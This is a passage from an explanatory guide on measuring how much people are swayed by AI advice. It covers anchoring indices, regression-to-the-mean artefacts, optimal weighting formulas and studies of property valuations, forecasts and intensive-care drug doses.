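| Right | Wrong | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The second row contains the six harmful switches. They make up 3 percent of the 200 X-rays but 30 percent of the 20 in which the clinician could have made a harmful switch, so the rate depends heavily on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divided their 38 negative consultations by all 560 AI-aided estimates, which gives about 7 percent. The rate must be higher among estimates where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

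In the first and last rows, the clinician already agreed with the AI, so the three changes there can't have come from following its label. They give a rough estimate of how often the clinician changes an answer anyway. This estimate is probably too low for the other rows, because people and AI systems tend to disagree about the harder images.

Turning a numerical estimate into a label can also make a small change count as a switch. Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, since one form of DNA sequencing requires that percentage. An expert who said 26 percent the first time and 24 percent the second would have switched labels, despite moving only two points.

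When clinicians see an AI's label before reading an X-ray, there is no first answer to compare with their final one. A clinic can instead measure the label's effect by randomly assigning clinicians to read the same X-ray with a wrong label or with no label. If 40 percent of those shown the wrong label and 15 percent of those shown no label misread the X-ray, the wrong label raised the error rate by 25 percentage points.

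### How noise can look like influence

Measures that start from a first estimate share a weakness, because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice, even without advice in between.

Suppose a house is worth 300,000 and the software values it correctly, but the valuer never sees the software's figure. The valuer estimates the price twice, a few weeks apart, and doesn't remember the first estimate when making the second. Each estimate is equally likely to be 270,000, 300,000 or 330,000, so there are nine equally likely pairs. An analyst who believed the valuer had seen the software's figure before the second estimate would calculate the following weights.

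| First estimate | Second estimate | Weight of advice | After trimming | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 270,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 270,000 | 300,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 270,000 | 330,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 300,000 | 270,000 | undefined | undefined | 0.5 |
| 300,000 | 300,000 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 300,000 | 330,000 | undefined | undefined | 0.5 |
| 330,000 | 270,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
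| 330,000 | 300,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 330,000 | 330,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of defined values** | | **1** | **0.67** | **0.54** |

The software had no influence, yet the result from the plain formula would indicate complete adoption, and the results from the other two would indicate substantial influence. Because of regression to the mean, a valuer who guessed too low the first time will probably guess higher the second time. An accurate AI's figure is close to the truth, so a valuer whose error shrinks by chance also moves closer to the AI's figure.

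Regressing the second estimates on I and A doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the valuer's first estimates and the AI's figures have independent errors of the same size, and the houses vary widely in price. Because the second estimates follow the true prices, and the average of I and A is the best guide to a true price, the regression will give each a weight of about one half, even if the valuer never saw A.

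Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, deliberately produced the illusion of influence. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces on a scale from 1 to 8. After each rating, they told the students that the average rating from 200 other students was on the screen but invisible to them. In fact, a computer had assigned each face a group rating equal to the student's own or up to three points away. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, a standard analysis found that they had moved towards the invisible ratings. The sample was tiny, but the students never saw the group ratings, so any such effect had to be an artefact.

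The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen added the student's first rating to the regression. This worked because the computer had generated the group ratings from the student's own, so they contained no further information about the face. An accurate AI's answer does contain further information about the house or the X-ray, so adding the first estimate isn't enough in studies of AI advice.

How much random change affects the measured shift depends largely on how the two estimates were collected. Pálfi and colleagues' GPs were reminded of their first answer and answered again straight away, which limited random change. Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experts waited two weeks between their unaided and AI-aided estimates, and no group repeated the task without AI, so random change could account for part of the moderate pull they reported. But the experts were more accurate the second time,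 which random change alone wouldn't explain, so the AI probably had some influence too.

Assigning the advice at random solves the problem if the analysis compares groups. If some valuers see 270,000, others see 330,000, and all of them ignore the figure, each group's second estimates will average about 300,000 and the anchoring index will be close to 0. Individual weights of advice would still be misleading, because a valuer who started at 270,000, saw 330,000, ignored it and happened to say 300,000 the second time would score 0.5.

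The other remedy is a group that repeats the task after the same interval without AI. The employer should compare the two groups' second estimates of the same house:

influence = (average with AI − average without AI) / (AI's figure − average without AI)

Suppose the AI's figure is 360,000. If the second valuations average 300,000 in the group without AI and 330,000 in the group with AI, the result is 0.5. The comparison can't measure influence for houses where the AI's figure matches what people would have said anyway. For those houses, the only sign of influence would be valuations that lie closer together.

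### A checklist for testing one's own workplace

1. **Use closed cases with known outcomes**, such as houses that have since sold, so that no altered figure reaches a client. Remove cases that staff might recognise.
2. **Have some staff answer without AI first.** Their answers show which figures are believable. Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15th and 85th percentiles are one choice of anchors. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, uses one standard deviation above and below the average, which gives almost the same values if the answers follow a bell curve.
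3. **Randomise what people see.** For numbers, show a high or a low figure. For labels, show a right one, a wrong one or none. Explain the alterations to staff afterwards.
4. **Keep the usual screen, order and deadlines.** In an office that normally works AI-first, don't add a first estimate.
5. **If there is a first estimate, add a group that repeats the task without AI** after the same interval. Make everyone re-enter their answer, even if it hasn't changed.
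6. **Write down the analysis before looking at the results**: the formula, what happens to zero denominators and values outside 0 to 1, and how close to the AI's figure counts as copying.
7. **Include enough cases where the AI is wrong.** A clinic with only three wrong labels in its test can't estimate a rate of harmful switches.
8. **Recruit more people than a classroom demonstration needs.** The textbook chapter considers 20 enough when everyone answers questions with both high and low anchors, but its questions are difficult general-knowledge ones. Valuers who know their district may move less, and a smaller effect takes more people to detect.
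9. **Report the spread as well as the average**, including how many people ignored the AI and how many copied it.

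## Judging whether the movement is an error

A weight of advice of 0.5 doesn't show whether moving halfway to the software's figure was too far or not far enough. To judge that, an employer has to know how far the valuer should have moved, given the software's accuracy and what the valuer had reason to believe about it.

### Why following a credible adviser may not be a bias

Collins objected to the phrase "anchoring bias" in response to Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that an AI was 85 percent accurate when it was right only about 60 percent of the time. To avoid the AI's mistakes, participants would have had to ignore it only when it was wrong, but they had no reliable way to tell when that was. Trusting the stated accuracy also helped them when the AI was right. Collins compares their situation to one of his children telling him that a coin is normal and then flipping two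 heads. He still believes the coin is fair, because two heads are weak evidence against what he already had good reason to think.

If Collins is right, the employer can be partly to blame for bad valuations. Suppose it tells valuers that the software is usually within 5 percent of the sale price, when it is usually within 15. The valuers may then give the software exactly the weight it would deserve if the claim were true.

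### Advice that people know is useless

Collins's objection only applies if the adviser is credible. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) ran four experiments in which they presented advice as useless, and people still moved their estimates towards it. Some participants may have used the advice on purpose, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for intentional use. The shift they attributed to anchoring also didn't depend on how good the advice was.

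In his dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010) had already found that people couldn't fully discount numbers that were supposedly random, computer-generated and without validity. He offered two explanations. Participants may have misjudged the numbers' validity, which would partly support Collins's argument, since someone who suspects that a number means something has a reason to use it. The other explanation is essentially selective accessibility.

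In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but still moved towards them. The weight was related to people's confidence only when the information was framed as advice, which suggests that they moved towards the arbitrary anchors without considering them informative.

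People may find useless figures hard to discard because they try to correct for them. Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter, in *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking*, asked 159 people to use valid and invalid quotations from two construction firms to estimate the cost of building a house. Participants tried to process the invalid quotations and correct for them later instead of ignoring them. To correct properly, they would have needed to know how far the invalid figures had already shifted their estimates.

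People can therefore move further toward a displayed number than its information justifies. But they gave arbitrary numbers less weight than advice, so this effect probably explains only part of a good AI system's influence.

### The best weight for a numerical estimate

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived the best weight for a person with one adviser. They assumed that the two make independent errors and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let P be the typical size (standard deviation) of the person's errors and S that of the AI system's. If the person gives the AI's figure a weight of w, the average squared error of the final estimate is:

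(1 − w)²P² + w²S²

This is smallest when:

best weight on the AI = P² / (P² + S²)

If the valuer's typical error is 20,000 and the software's is 10,000, the best weight on the software's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8, where 400 and 100 are the squared errors in thousands. A valuer who moves halfway to that estimate, a weight of 0.5, is using the software too little. Copying the software would be better, because any weight below 0.6 gives a larger typical error than the software's own 10,000.

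Errors are rarely independent when the valuer and the software rely on the same neighbouring sales. If r is the correlation between their errors, the average squared error gains the term 2w(1 − w)rPS, and the best weight becomes:

best weight on the AI = (P² − rPS) / (P² + S² − 2rPS)

With a correlation of 0.3, the best weight in the example rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. At a correlation of 0.5, the weight reaches 1, because the valuer's estimate adds nothing useful to the software's. Above 0.5, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which would mean going past the software's figure. An office would need very reliable estimates of all three quantities before trying that.

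The table shows the typical error, in thousands, for a valuer whose own typical error is 20,000.

| Weight on the AI | AI error 10, independent | AI error 10, correlation 0.5 | AI error 40, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

A valuer who moves halfway toward the AI's estimate in both cases relies too little on the good system and too much on the poor one, and with the poor one does worse than they would have alone.

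An employer can estimate P, S and r from closed cases by comparing the valuers' unaided estimates and the software's figures with sale prices. If the software's figures are on average 15,000 too high, the employer should subtract that amount from them first. Sale prices are also noisy, since one keen buyer can push a price up. This noise makes the valuer and the software both look less accurate, and makes their errors look correlated. If the noise has a spread of 17,000, the simpler formula gives a weight of only 0.64 in the example. The formula for correlated errors is safer because it still gives 0.8.

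Valuers won't know these numbers exactly. Suppose the valuer in the example thinks the software's squared error is three-quarters of their own, when it is really a quarter. The valuer will choose a weight of 0.57 and have a typical error of about 10,300. That is worse than the 8,900 possible with the best weight, but better than the 11,200 from simple averaging. Bednarik and Schultze find that averaging does best mainly when the two are about equally accurate or the difference between them is hard to judge.

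The formula describes averages over many houses and can mislead in a single case. If the valuer's first estimate is 300,000 and the software's figure is 360,000, a weight of 0.8 on the software gives 348,000. But if their typical errors really are 20,000 and 10,000, independent and roughly bell-shaped, the two figures should differ by 60,000 or more for fewer than one house in a hundred. The valuer should therefore check for a wrong floor area before combining them.

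### The best response when two labels disagree

With labels, what matters is how often the AI is right when it and the clinician disagree. Suppose the clinician alone is right about 70 percent of X-rays and the AI about 85 percent, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 X-rays:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 595 | 105 |
| Clinician wrong | 255 | 45 |

The clinician and the AI disagree about 360 X-rays, and the AI is right about 255 of those, or 71 percent. A clinician who can't tell which disagreements the AI is right about should switch to the AI's answer every time. This raises accuracy from 70 to 85 percent, but it also replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 105 cases. An auditor who looked only at those 105 files would see a clinician repeatedly giving up correct diagnoses because of the AI, even though the clinician was following the best available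 policy.

If the AI is right only 60 percent of the time, it and the clinician disagree about 460 X-rays, and the AI is right about 180 of those, or 39 percent. The clinician should then keep their first answer, because always switching to the AI's answer would lower their accuracy from 70 to 60 percent.

When the clinician and the AI make more of the same mistakes, the case for following the more accurate one when they disagree is stronger. If the clinician and the 85-percent-accurate AI are both wrong about 100 X-rays instead of 45, they disagree about 250, and the AI is right about 200 of those, or 80 percent.

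A clinician who knows which of their own diagnoses are unreliable can do better than by following a blanket rule. If the errors are independent and the AI is equally accurate for healthy and sick patients, the clinician should switch to the AI's answer whenever their chance of being right about this X-ray is below 85 percent. A clinician with a 90 percent chance of being right should stay, since the AI's disagreement lowers that chance only to about 61 percent. This assumes the clinician's confidence is well founded and a missed pneumonia is no worse than a false alarm.

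Some decisions have no right answer, so these benchmarks can't be applied to them. Choi and colleagues randomly assigned people one of two pension recommendations, which came from two OpenAI models with identical information about the products. The aggressive recommendation led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. Neither group was clearly wrong, but the risk people took depended partly on which model had advised them. An employer might object to that even if every participant had behaved sensibly.

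### How people revised their beliefs about faces

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, compared people's revisions with a benchmark of this kind. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its recommendations. The 377 participants, all US residents, each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each face, they used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw the AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. One randomly chosen answer, from before or after the advice, determined their chance of a $6 bonus, so they had a reason to take both answers seriously.

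The AI judged 76 percent of the faces correctly. The experimenters gave roughly half the participants this figure, along with the AI's accuracy for people over 21 and for people under 21. They told the others nothing about its accuracy.

The AI recommended "over" for 82.5 percent of the older faces and 30 percent of the younger ones. If its errors were independent of the participant's, an "over" recommendation should have multiplied the odds that someone was over 21 by 82.5 / 30, or 2.75. Participants departed from this in three ways:

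- Those who were unsure moved too little. A belief of 45 percent should have risen to about 69 percent, but participants between 40 and 50 percent rose by only about 8 points.
- Those who already agreed hardly moved at all. A belief of 70 percent should have risen to about 87 percent, but above roughly 62 percent there was no detectable change on average.
- Those who strongly disagreed moved too far. Participants who had put the probability at 10 percent or less went from an average of 2.5 percent to 32 percent, although even a belief of 10 percent should have risen only to about 23 percent.

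Overall, participants left 78.6 percent of their answers unchanged and moved an average of 7 points towards the AI. Those who knew the AI's accuracy revised their answers in much the same way as those who didn't. One reason may be that both groups, when asked afterwards, estimated its accuracy at about 67 or 68 percent on average.

A simple rule fitted the averages better than distorted versions of the benchmark did. Under this rule, people keep their belief if it is already on the AI's side of 50 percent, and otherwise move it a little over halfway to 50 percent. Nobody who followed the rule exactly would ever change sides. But participants' answers did become more accurate, so some of them must have moved further than the rule predicts.

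The benchmark is open to dispute. The participants and the AI judged the same photographs, so their errors may not have been independent, and Kovach and colleagues point out that even the informed group didn't know how the AI performed on the faces they found difficult. If it tended to make the same mistakes they did, its agreement was weaker evidence than the formula implies. The large moves by people who strongly disagreed may also have been sensible, because many participants gave near-certain answers after a few seconds, and someone who says 2 percent may not be that sure.

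The accuracy figures don't depend on these assumptions. If any belief above 50 percent counts as "over", participants were right 61.8 percent of the time before the advice and 66.2 percent afterwards. The AI alone was more accurate than 91 percent of participants were after revising their answers, so most would have made fewer mistakes by copying it.

Kovach and colleagues compare this with a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much of the AI's information duplicated their own.

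### Moving too little towards better advisers

Collins thinks the usual problem is that people move too little, and older research gives this view some support. In a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were more willing to use a forecasting model if they could alter its forecasts, and this improved their performance because more of them used it. When Collins reanalysed the data for those who chose the model, he found that their alterations didn't help. People who could make only small adjustments did about as well as the unaltered model, and people who could change ten of its forecasts did worse.

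A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covering 370 results from 106 studies, found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, although creative tasks were often an exception. The best weighting of the two answers would do at least as well as the better partner, so people in these studies were generally combining the answers badly. They could have moved either too little or too far toward the AI's answer. Where the person was the better partner, a poor combined result suggests that they moved too far.

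Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile this with the useless-advice experiments. As Choi and colleagues summarise the work in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's, but the weight they give each changes little with how informative it is. They therefore rely too much on algorithms when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable. A valuer who gave software about the same weight whatever its quality would underuse good software and overuse bad software.

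Another defence of stopping short is that further adjustment takes time and may improve the estimate only slightly. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman argued in 2015 that anchoring and adjustment can be "resource-rational", meaning that it is the best strategy once we count the effort of working out an answer. A valuer with forty houses to value this week may be right to stop 5,000 short of the best figure if getting closer would take another hour. The employer may still consider this an error, because the client loses the 5,000 to save the valuer an hour.

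This defence doesn't easily explain why people move towards useless advice. Someone who has already recorded an estimate saves the most effort by keeping it, so they gain nothing by shifting it towards a worthless number.

### Tests that separate error from sound use

The clearest test adapts the wheel of fortune experiment. In a practice session with closed cases, the employer could draw a high or low figure at random, then ask the valuers for their valuations. The valuers have to see the draw, so that nobody suspects the figure is informative.

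A test using discredited advice is closer to ordinary work. The software shows half the valuers a high figure and half a low one, and then they all learn that their figure belonged to a house in another town. The two groups' valuations should agree on average.

Doing worse with AI than without it is more ambiguous evidence of error. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. When accuracy was not rewarded, people with access to the advice answered more questions but got fewer right than people without it, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. This is evidence of harm, but whether those people reasoned badly depends on what they had been led to expect from the AI.

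An employer can also check whether bad advice sways people as much as good advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI argued against each student's first answer. It persuaded 95 percent of the students for whom it had always been right and 61 percent of those for whom it had always been wrong.

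The 61 percent switching rate is hard to defend as sound updating. Each question had only two possible answers and the adviser had been wrong every time, so students had a reason to keep their own answers. The researchers did pick a fifth question on which the student felt unsure, and they estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

Without feedback, people had much less to go on. Jones and colleagues report that, across four experiments, a consistently wrong AI persuaded people 48 percent of the time without feedback, and a consistently right one 38 percent. With feedback, the figures were 21 and 67 percent. The 21 percent is well below the 61 percent in the first experiment, probably because later experiments ended with a question people felt confident about. Without feedback, the wrong AI persuaded people about as often as the right one, which shows that they couldn't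 tell good advice from bad. That is dangerous, but it isn't necessarily a fault in their reasoning.

An employer should therefore give valuers the software's track record before running this test. If the software is accurate for modern flats and poor for old farmhouses, valuers who know this should give it more weight for the flats. If they move just as far towards it for the farmhouses, they aren't using what they know about its accuracy.

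## Checking numerical estimates: prices, forecasts and drug doses

In 1987, long before websites offered automatic valuations, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and then value it, changing only the listing price they saw. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 gave an average valuation of $114,204, while those who saw $149,900 gave $128,754. Dividing the $14,550 difference in average valuations by the $30,000 difference in listing prices gives an anchoring index of about 0.49.

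Although the agents had walked through the house, changing the listing price they were shown still moved their estimates by almost half the difference between the listing prices. Some of that movement may have been sensible, because a real listing price reflects what the seller and the seller's agent know about the house. The students and agents didn't know that the experimenters had chosen this one.

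Later experiments with property professionals found effects of similar size. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an index of 67 percent among estate agents in a field experiment. In *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026) gave 170 Polish property professionals a short description of a flat that ended with a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 zlotys. Both prices were well outside the range the researchers expected professionals to give. Five experts who saw no price had valued the flat at 217,000 zlotys on average. The participants' valuations averaged 195,882 with the low price and 267,508 with the high one, an index of 46 percent.

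Kazak and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy, and concluded that the anchors affected people regardless of how long they had worked in property. Their test couldn't really show this, because it correlated experience with errors that counted as positive when a valuation was too high and negative when it was too low. If experienced people had resisted both anchors better, their errors would have been smaller in both directions, and the two improvements would largely have cancelled out in the correlation. They did notice that errors varied most among people with five years' experience or less.

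*(De)Noise* (2024) describes an experiment in which the figures, unlike those above, came from software. People estimated the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates, either alone or with the estimates of a simple statistical model. The group without the model shows how much people change their estimates on a second look anyway.

### How an online valuation moves asking prices

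Zillow, an American property website, displays an automatic valuation called the Zestimate just below the asking price of each listed home. It also publishes Zestimates for homes that aren't for sale, so owners can see one before they set an asking price.

Zestimates and asking prices would be close even if owners never looked at Zillow, because both reflect the same facts about a house, such as its number of bedrooms. Fu, Jin and Liu's *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (2023) uses three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019 to test whether the estimate itself affects asking prices. If an update gave more value to a second bathroom, for example, owners of two-bathroom houses would see a higher estimate even though neither their houses nor the market had changed that day. The researchers compared asking prices before and after the updates, using only the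 changes in Zestimates that they could predict from the homes' recorded features.

A 1 percent higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733 percent. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, the increase was 0.579 percent. The second figure is probably more reliable, because owners had less time to change their own opinions of features such as bathrooms.

The effect on selling prices was much smaller and less certain. With the asking price held constant, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the selling price by 0.081 percent. This estimate comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh. When the researchers left out the June update, it fell to 0.054 percent, a result that chance could easily have produced. They found no reliable effect on whether a home sold.

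If these averages applied to a house worth 300,000, a Zestimate 10 percent too high would raise the asking price by about 22,000 but add only about 2,400 to the selling price at a given asking price. The 2,400 leaves out any effect of a higher asking price on what buyers pay, which the study didn't measure separately. An owner can ask for any amount, but a buyer can compare the house with others nearby and walk away.

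An employer who wants to repeat this analysis needs to save the figures that people saw. Zillow's graph of a home's past Zestimates doesn't provide them, because Zillow calculates the graph by running its current algorithm on old data. Fu and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting the pages for about 800,000 homes every two weeks for two years.

### How a valuation can train the next valuation

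Zillow uses asking prices and selling prices to update its estimates. An estimate that is too high can therefore affect later estimates in several steps:

1. The owner sees the estimate and asks for more than they otherwise would have.
2. Zillow raises its estimate for the house in response to the asking price.
3. Buyers see the asking price and the new estimate, and one of them pays slightly more.
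4. The algorithm uses both prices to value similar houses nearby, whose owners then see higher estimates.

How long the error lasts depends on how much of it remains after each round. The following table applies the study's averages repeatedly to estimates that start 10 percent too high across a whole neighbourhood. It covers two hypothetical cases, one in which the algorithm learns only from asking prices and one in which it learns only from selling prices.

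| Round | Error if the algorithm learns from asking prices | Error if it learns from selling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 3.9% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 2.9% | under 0.01% |

The error shrinks in both columns because each effect is smaller than one, but it shrinks far more slowly when the algorithm learns from asking prices. Companies that build valuation software therefore have good reason to train it on completed sales where they can.

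Fu and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation with 10,000 similar homes. In week 21 they raised the estimates by an average of 20 percent. Asking prices jumped, selling prices rose less, and both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Averaging also helped, because basing an estimate on many homes dilutes an error in any one of them and lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Errors that affect a whole market in the same direction don't cancel out.

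The researchers conclude that such disturbances are short-lived, but someone who bought in the first few weeks would still have paid too much. The simulation may also be too optimistic. As the researchers describe it, selling prices depend on a baseline and the Zestimate, so a high asking price raises the selling price only by raising the Zestimate. If buyers also respond to the asking price directly, the error would last longer.

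They looked for the same pattern after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Homes already on the market then sold unexpectedly well in some areas and unexpectedly badly in others. Between May and August, asking prices for newly listed homes were 4 to 5 percent higher in the first group of areas than in the second, after adjusting for differences between the homes. By the autumn the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was still above 2 percent, and its margin of error included the original 4 to 5 percent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the gap did not keep growing than that it disappeared.

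The loop also makes software look more accurate than it is. Suppose a house would have sold for 300,000 if nobody had seen an estimate. The software values it at 330,000, and the buyer pays 302,400. The software's measured error is now 27,600 instead of 30,000, although its valuation hasn't improved. An employer who uses sale prices to decide how much weight to give the software's estimates will give them slightly too much.

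A larger distortion comes from measuring accuracy after the asking price is known. In March 2022, Zillow claimed a typical error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market, where its estimates could draw on the sellers' asking prices, and 6.9 percent for other homes. The 6.9 percent figure is the relevant one for an owner who is still deciding what to ask.

### Whether sellers are anchoring or learning

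Fu and colleagues' evidence that Zestimates influence asking prices is strong, but it doesn't show that owners give them too much weight. Zillow changes its algorithm to make it more accurate, so an owner who raises the asking price after an update may be responding sensibly to a better estimate. The owner would have no way of knowing that the estimate changed because of the software and not the market.

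*New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, an association for operations researchers, describes a study that treats the Zestimate as useful information. Runshan Fu and different colleagues modeled the housing market using data on 4,027 homes in Pittsburgh. They estimate that the Zestimate increases sellers' profit by 4.36 percent on average and buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 5.94 percent. Owners who are more certain what their house is worth are less likely to sell it for too little.

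An inaccurate estimate can still help. In the model, buyers gained a larger surplus on 73 percent of the homes with Zestimates that were too high, while sellers made a higher profit on only 44 percent of the homes with Zestimates that were too low. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people use the estimate, because nobody observed the same homes being sold without one. They show that the estimate's influence can be beneficial overall, even if some owners stay too close to it.

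A displayed valuation can also affect prices for reasons other than anchoring. Fischer, Hauf and Stehle (2026), in *How do assessed values affect the transaction prices of homes?*, studied the values that local officials in New York State assign to homes for property tax. An unexpectedly high value lowered the selling price by about 1 percent because buyers expected to pay more tax, whereas anchoring would have raised the price. The researchers conclude that anchoring played no major role. However, the drop was smaller just after the values came out, so anchoring may have partly offset the tax effect for a few months.

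This result doesn't contradict the Zillow study, because a Zestimate doesn't determine anyone's tax bill. But it does mean that an analyst has to check whether a figure affects prices in ways other than by influencing people's judgment. For example, if a bank won't lend more than the software's valuation, selling prices will stay near that valuation even if every buyer and seller ignores it when judging what the house is worth.

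An employer therefore can't tell anchoring from sensible learning using sales records alone. They would need a case where the number changes but the information doesn't, as in the tests with random draws and discredited figures described earlier.

### Forecasts that people leave alone and forecasts they tinker with

People also anchor when they predict future quantities. *Fooling with facts* (2019) analysed about 13,000 predictions that people made on an app after seeing factual figures as hints. The hints moved predictions by roughly 60 percent of the size of the anchor. People with a good record on the app shifted their predictions as much as everyone else. Using the hints wasn't necessarily a mistake, because they were factual, but the study concludes that they had too much influence.

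In many companies, software produces a sales forecast and a manager then adjusts it. A manager who knows about a large order that the software doesn't account for may still stay too close to the software's figure. Managers may also change the forecast when they have no extra information.

Tinkering with forecasts was already a problem before current AI tools. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, managers' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Managers probably make large changes for a specific reason, such as a sales promotion, but may make small ones only because the number looks a bit low. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, which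 suggests that managers were too optimistic.

A company can check its own records with a regression:

actual sales − software's forecast = a + b × (final forecast − software's forecast) + error

The left side is the change the software's forecast needed, and the bracket on the right is the change the manager made. The value of b shows how the two were related.

| Value of b | What it suggests about the changes |
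|---|---|
| Above 1 | They went in the right direction but were too small |
| About 1 | They were about the right size on average |
| Between 0 and 1 | They went in the right direction but were too large, or included random changes |
| About 0 | They contained no useful information |
| Below 0 | They tended to go in the wrong direction |

For example, if the software forecasts 1,000 units, the manager raises this to 1,100, and sales turn out to be 1,200, the change should have been twice as large. If this happens regularly, b will be about 2.

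b can equal 1 even when both problems are present. For example, a manager might make only half of each necessary change and also add a random amount that is typically as large as that half. The small changes alone would give a b of 2, but the random amounts bring it down to 1. If the software's typical error is 100 units, the manager's final forecasts will have a typical error of about 71. Without the random amounts it would be 50, and if the manager also made the full changes it would be zero. Repeating some cases and randomising the displayed forecast, as in the earlier checklist, would separate the random changes from the influence of the software's figure.

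Sales records can be a misleading check on a forecast, because the forecast can limit sales. If a shop expects to sell 1,000 coats and orders 1,000, it can't sell 1,200, even if 1,200 customers want one. The low forecast then looks perfect, and a manager who wanted to order more looks wrong. The company should exclude products that sold out from the comparison, or estimate how many more customers would have bought them.

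Prices are harder to check, because nobody knows what would have happened at the other price. If an algorithm suggests 50 for a hotel room and the manager charges 60, an empty room doesn't prove that 50 would have filled it. A company could let the manager propose changes but apply only a random half of them, then compare the income from the two halves. This also shows whether the algorithm influences the manager too much or too little. Fu and colleagues, for instance, cite research that found that few Airbnb hosts accepted the company's suggested prices.

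In a 2025 survey of 250 British estate agents who used the software platform Alto, 78 percent said they relied heavily on automated valuations, but 73 percent said they didn't fully trust them. Nearly a third said they changed the figures by between £10,001 and £20,000 (Property Reporter, *AI property valuations fail to reflect true value, say most estate agents*, 2025). The survey didn't measure whether these changes improved the valuations.

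Language model forecasts are convenient for testing anchoring because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Suppose a company asks a model to estimate the chance that a supplier will deliver late, and it answers 30 percent on one run and 50 percent on another. The company could show each answer to a random half of its forecasters, without having to invent a false figure. If their final estimates average 36 and 44 percent, the anchoring index is 8 / 20, or 0.4. The pension experiment with two OpenAI models, described earlier, worked in a similar way.

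The two runs differ mostly by chance, but that difference would end up in the company's forecasts. Showing everyone the average of several runs would remove much of it.

### Drug doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive-care doctors on written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose an hourly dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. After four practice cases, each doctor treated twelve patients under four conditions:

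- the patient's data alone
- the data and a chart of the doses that other doctors had given similar patients
- the data and the doses suggested by AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients
- the data, the same AI suggestion and the five patient features that had contributed most to it

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses. Compared with doctors who saw only the data, average fluid doses differed by 70 millilitres an hour among doctors shown colleagues' doses, 90 among those shown the AI suggestion and 85 among those shown the explained suggestion. For the vasopressor, the differences were 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. For both drugs, the differences were statistically significant with either kind of AI suggestion but not with colleagues' doses.

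The evidence doesn't firmly support the researchers' conclusion that the AI's suggestion influenced doctors more than colleagues' doses did. The AI's effect was statistically significant and the colleagues' effect was not, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. The fluid figures were only 20 millilitres apart, with standard deviations above 80. Doctors also saw colleagues' doses as a spread of values, while the AI gave a single dose, which is easier to copy.

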